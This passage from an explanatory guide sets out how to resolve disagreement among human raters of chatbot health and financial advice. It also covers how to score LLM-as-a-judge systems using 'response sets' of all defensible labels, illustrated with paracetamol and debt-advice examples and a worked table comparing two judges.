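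Even a unanimous panel of experts should be able to cite evidence for its verdict, because people who trained on the same textbook can share its mistakes. For decades, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, but in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium caused most of them.

### Deciding what to do with each split

A team can't run every test on every disputed answer. The *VariErr NLI* annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to roughly 20 minutes of work per item for the four of them. It is cheaper to collect a one-sentence reason with each original label and use it to decide what to do next:

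1. **Look for serious harm.** If any rater gives a plausible reason why the advice could cause serious harm, send the answer to an expert immediately, whatever the vote. Don't use it as an example of safe advice in the meantime.
2. **Correct slips and misreadings.** Return other disputed answers to their raters with the instructions and everyone's reasons. Change the labels that people withdraw, and keep a record of the originals.
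3. **Send disputes about facts to experts.** Do the same when raters say they don't know enough. If the experts agree and can cite established fact or accepted practice, use their label as the reference label.
4. **Add context when the label depends on the user.** Write a separate version for each relevant type of user and have people rate the versions separately.
5. **Clarify the criterion when its wording caused the split.** Then have raters judge the affected answers again.
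6. **Keep the distribution when informed people still disagree.** Record how many chose each label and why. Leave out ratings from people who lacked the relevant facts.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) propose a similar way of sorting items, using an annotation tool that measures ambiguity and disagreement separately. Ambiguous items get more context, which Chen and Zhang note is often impractical to collect for every item in advance. Items that people disagree about go to a group discussion, which also produces new guidelines. For safety ratings, it makes sense to consult experts before any discussion, because non-experts can persuade each other of the wrong answer.

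Under this procedure, the paracetamol answer goes straight to a pharmacist, because one rater has already mentioned the double dose. The debt answer becomes two items, one about a user with a secure income and one about a user who may soon lose theirs. If the developer also needs to know how good the advice is when the chatbot knows nothing about the user's job, the developer should keep the original item and record the debt advisers' three-to-two split with it.

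The procedure begins only when raters disagree, so it misses dangerous answers that they all rate safe. The team should also send experts a random sample of the answers with unanimous safe ratings.

### Scoring a judge when several labels are defensible

Many teams test an automated judge by comparing its labels with the majority label. For the original debt answer, this method would count "unsafe" as wrong even though two of the five advisers chose it. Accepting either label is fairer, but it doesn't show whether the judge can detect that both are defensible.

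*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking human raters and LLM judges for every label they consider reasonable, called a response set. The usual method, forced choice, makes each rater pick one label even if they think two are reasonable.

Suppose ten debt advisers rate the original debt answer. Seven consider both labels reasonable, two accept only "safe" and one accepts only "unsafe". When they have to choose, six pick "safe" and four pick "unsafe". The team runs two automated judges many times on the same answer:

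| | Chooses "unsafe" when forced | Accepts "safe" | Accepts "unsafe" | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt advisers | 40% | 90% | 80% | |
| Judge A | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Judge B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01 |

The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the judge's acceptance rates and the advisers'. For judge A, it is (0.9 − 0.6)² + (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.25. Judge A matches the advisers' forced choices perfectly but never accepts both labels at once. Judge B usually picks "unsafe" when it has to choose, but accepts almost the same labels as the advisers.

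This difference can affect what users see. If the developer blocks any answer that at least half of the advisers could reasonably call unsafe, it would block this one if it relied on the advisers' response sets or on judge B, but would show it to users if it relied on judge A.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the idea on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine now-outdated commercial models as judges. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice labels led to results up to 31% worse than choosing one by response sets. The judges also handled uncertain cases differently. On one task about fluent writing, judges that chose the negative label also rated the positive one as reasonable between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

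The main weakness is that the datasets contained no response sets from people. The researchers simulated them under different assumptions about how often people who chose one label would also have accepted the other. The results show that forced choice can badly mislead a team, but not how often this happens with real raters of health or financial advice.

Response sets take raters more effort, but a team may not need them for every answer. In the simulations, collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items and using them to adjust the forced choices on the rest worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full distribution of labels instead of the majority label. This worked fairly well when few people would have accepted both labels, but judge A would get a perfect score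 on the debt answer.

They also recommend removing the uncertainty where possible, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Instructions for safety ratings could tell people to choose "maybe" when the advice would be safe for some likely users and unsafe for others.

Response sets should come from people who know enough to judge the answer. If several non-experts accept both labels for the paracetamol answer, they are unsure about the facts, and "safe" is still wrong. A team should therefore score its judge on such answers against the single correct label, and report that score separately from the score on ambiguous answers.
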